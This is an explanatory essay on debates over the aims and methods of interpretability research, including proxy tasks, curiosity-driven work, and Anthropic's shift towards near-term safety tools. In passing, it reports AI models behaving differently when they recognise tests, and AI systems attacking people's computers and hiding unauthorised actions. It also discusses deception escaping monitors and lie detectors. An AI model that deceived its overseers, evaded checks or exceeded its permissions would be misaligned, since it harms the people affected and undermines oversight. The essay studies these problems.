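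Simple tests can also fail to distinguish between two explanations of a model's behavior. Nanda gave Wiblin an example based on ROME, the method for editing facts. Someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gives directions to the tower through Rome. The edit seems to have replaced one record in a database, but it could instead have left the old record in place and added ten new ones that outweigh it. Nanda said later work found errors that fit the second explanation. For example, if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model might answer "Rome".

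Either suppressing knowledge or removing it might be enough for a demonstration. The difference matters more if a company wants to remove knowledge of biological weapons from a model before releasing the weights. A model can refuse every dangerous question while still containing the knowledge, and people who have the weights can often undo the suppression with little effort. A better proxy task would measure how much further training it takes to bring the knowledge back, but somebody has to suspect that the knowledge is still there before designing such a test.

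Nanda and colleagues recognise that a method can succeed on a test task and still fail at the real goal. For example, a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test but miss a model that deceives more subtly. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task could differ from the real goal.

Proxy tasks might also crowd out research into how models work. A method that uses activations takes more resources and is more complicated than a prompt, yet it has to beat the prompt to count as a success. Researchers might then drop projects that were teaching them something about models. The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding, because researchers can use their explanation to make a surprising prediction and then check it. This would address much of the concern if the whole field did it, although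 checking a prediction takes more effort than scoring a benchmark.

### Should research have to be useful?

David Bau, whose research group developed ROME, responded to Nanda's team at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to the glass industry of Murano, near Venice. By 1600, its craftsmen were grinding lenses for spectacles, which let people with poor eyesight keep working. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built his own and improved the magnification from three times to twenty. Venice's senators recognized its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed his spyglass at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

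Bau sorts interpretability research by its purpose. Some of it is meant to detect deception, and he expects more of that. Some is meant to expand human knowledge, for example by teaching people things that only an AI has learned. He considers this the most important kind and thinks there is too little of it. The rest addresses scientific questions about thought, belief and meaning. LLMs are a second example of intelligence, and one that people can take apart, which Bau thinks is reason enough to study them.

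The Galileo story shows that people can't always foresee the value of a discovery, but it is one case, chosen because it turned out well. Curious people have also spent years on questions that led nowhere. One reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he was already trying to settle a debate about the solar system. Bau agreed and changed the text. In the revised version, Galileo has a question that his observations could help answer, which is closer to what DeepMind recommends.

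Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related objection in a comment on the DeepMind post. He thought that asking how each project will have an impact, or whether it will produce useful results within ten years, steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo also worried that much of the AI safety field had stopped trying to solve the main problem and was settling for small improvements.

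Other commenters disagreed. One said that small improvements account for the vast majority of progress. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven AI development, and so had helped create the danger. Ngo replied that AI researchers had tried to understand thinking in the field's first decades, but that deep learning researchers had set this aside to pursue scores, which are easier to measure.

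Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries, and they want part of the field to continue it. Their argument is about what an additional researcher should work on. They believe interpretability already attracts too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy it most. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that the findings help with.

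Nanda and colleagues also describe a successful exception. Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which found that Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests had suppressed some of its misbehaviour, usually starts with an interesting question and tries whatever comes to mind. The group finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the work. Nanda and colleagues think this group can justify more freedom, but that most of their readers should keep to stricter limits.

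Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability work by whether it is "actionable", meaning that it leads people to do something outside interpretability that they wouldn't otherwise have done. They use two scales. One measures how precisely the researchers specify the action, from a remark that the work "could inform safety research" to full instructions. The other measures how well they have tested whether the action helps. Researchers who identified a bad set of training examples, removed it and showed that the model improved would score well on both.

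Some research that later proved valuable would have scored low on these scales. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues that described the MLP as a store of keys and values. The paper recommended no specific action, but it helped to inspire ROME, which Orgad and colleagues place near the top of both scales. They say that such exploratory work is essential and that not every project needs an immediate use. Their main complaint is about incentives, since researchers can publish a new method without an application, while reviewers may dismiss a useful application as "merely engineering".

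Usefulness is also an imperfect test of whether an explanation is true. ROME scores well for actionability, even though Hase and colleagues raised doubts about the explanation behind it. Builders may not mind those doubts, but they matter to anyone who plans to rely on the explanation in a new situation.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes an awkward period in which interpretability's success stories are increasing quickly but people still respond to its work with anything from scepticism to dismissal.

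### Anthropic changes its priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had made a similar change. The team had long tried to break models into interpretable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get. Translating activations into text, as NLAs do, has gone better, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it to the public. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was thinking or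 what in its situation led it to act. The company also wants to catch such behaviour during training and predict how training will affect later models. Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down.

The change came less than two months after Cammarata announced that models might be far easier to explain from their own neurons than researchers had feared. Both judgements could be right, because neurons that are easy to label might still not explain a security breach within 18 months.

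Anthropic's team still does basic science. It studies how models think and how they generalise from their training, and it now describes them at several levels of abstraction, much as Marr advised.

In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. With that year about to begin, Lindsey says in the announcement that the tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's longer forecast of five to ten years could still be right, since it runs to 2030 at the earliest. But he feared that very powerful AI might arrive first, and Anthropic's new priorities would make more sense if that is happening.

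### Facts, timescales and goals

Experiments could help settle some of these disagreements that are about facts, such as how much of a model a short explanation can capture. Researchers could write explanations of different lengths for the same behaviours and measure how well each predicts the effects of changes to the model that the explanation's authors haven't seen. If Cammarata is right, accuracy should rise quickly with length to nearly 100%. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, it should stay low until the explanations are too long to be useful. Nanda and colleagues expect something in between. They think a clear structure accounts for the main influences on a network's behaviour, but many lesser, messy rules also affect performance.

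The unexplained part of a model may matter for safety. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that deception might be hidden in the last 10% of a model, or even the last 1%. Nanda agreed that no method will provide certainty, and wants to combine several imperfect ones. If three checks each miss 30% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% will get past all three. If the checks all miss the same models, 30% will. White-box methods could therefore be worth adding if, as Goodfire reports of its probes, they catch cases that black-box methods miss. To find out, developers would have to test both kinds of method on models whose faults they already know.

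The evidence isn't yet good enough for a general answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it isn't clear that today's mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They list the question of when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem, and warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

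People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about timescales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full explanation would be worth 100 points and has a 10% chance of arriving in ten years, while a partial tool would be worth 10 points and has a 90% chance of arriving within a year. The full explanation has a slightly higher expected value, 10 points compared with 9. But if there is an even chance that people will make the most important decisions about AI before the ten years are up, the full explanation's expected value falls to 5, while the partial tool's falls very little. DeepMind's argument depends heavily on this sort of reasoning, and its researchers say they think advanced AI may come fairly soon. Someone who expected it in 40 years would have much better reason to follow Ngo's advice.

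AI could also shorten the research. Cammarata wants agents to run experiments on networks at a very large scale, and agents have already written descriptions of neurons for the companion paper. If agents could do ten years of this work in one year, the full explanation in the example would again become the better choice. The same agents would probably speed up AI development too, so interpretability researchers might gain less time than they expect.

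The remaining disagreement is about goals, and better measurements won't resolve it. DeepMind's researchers want advanced AI to go well and don't much mind whether their work counts as interpretability. Bau wants people to keep understanding the world when machines can do more of their thinking. He praises a project by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who looked inside an AI, found chess concepts that were new to human players, and taught the players to use them. Bau considers the project a success because people learned something, even though it did nothing to make the AI safer or better at chess.
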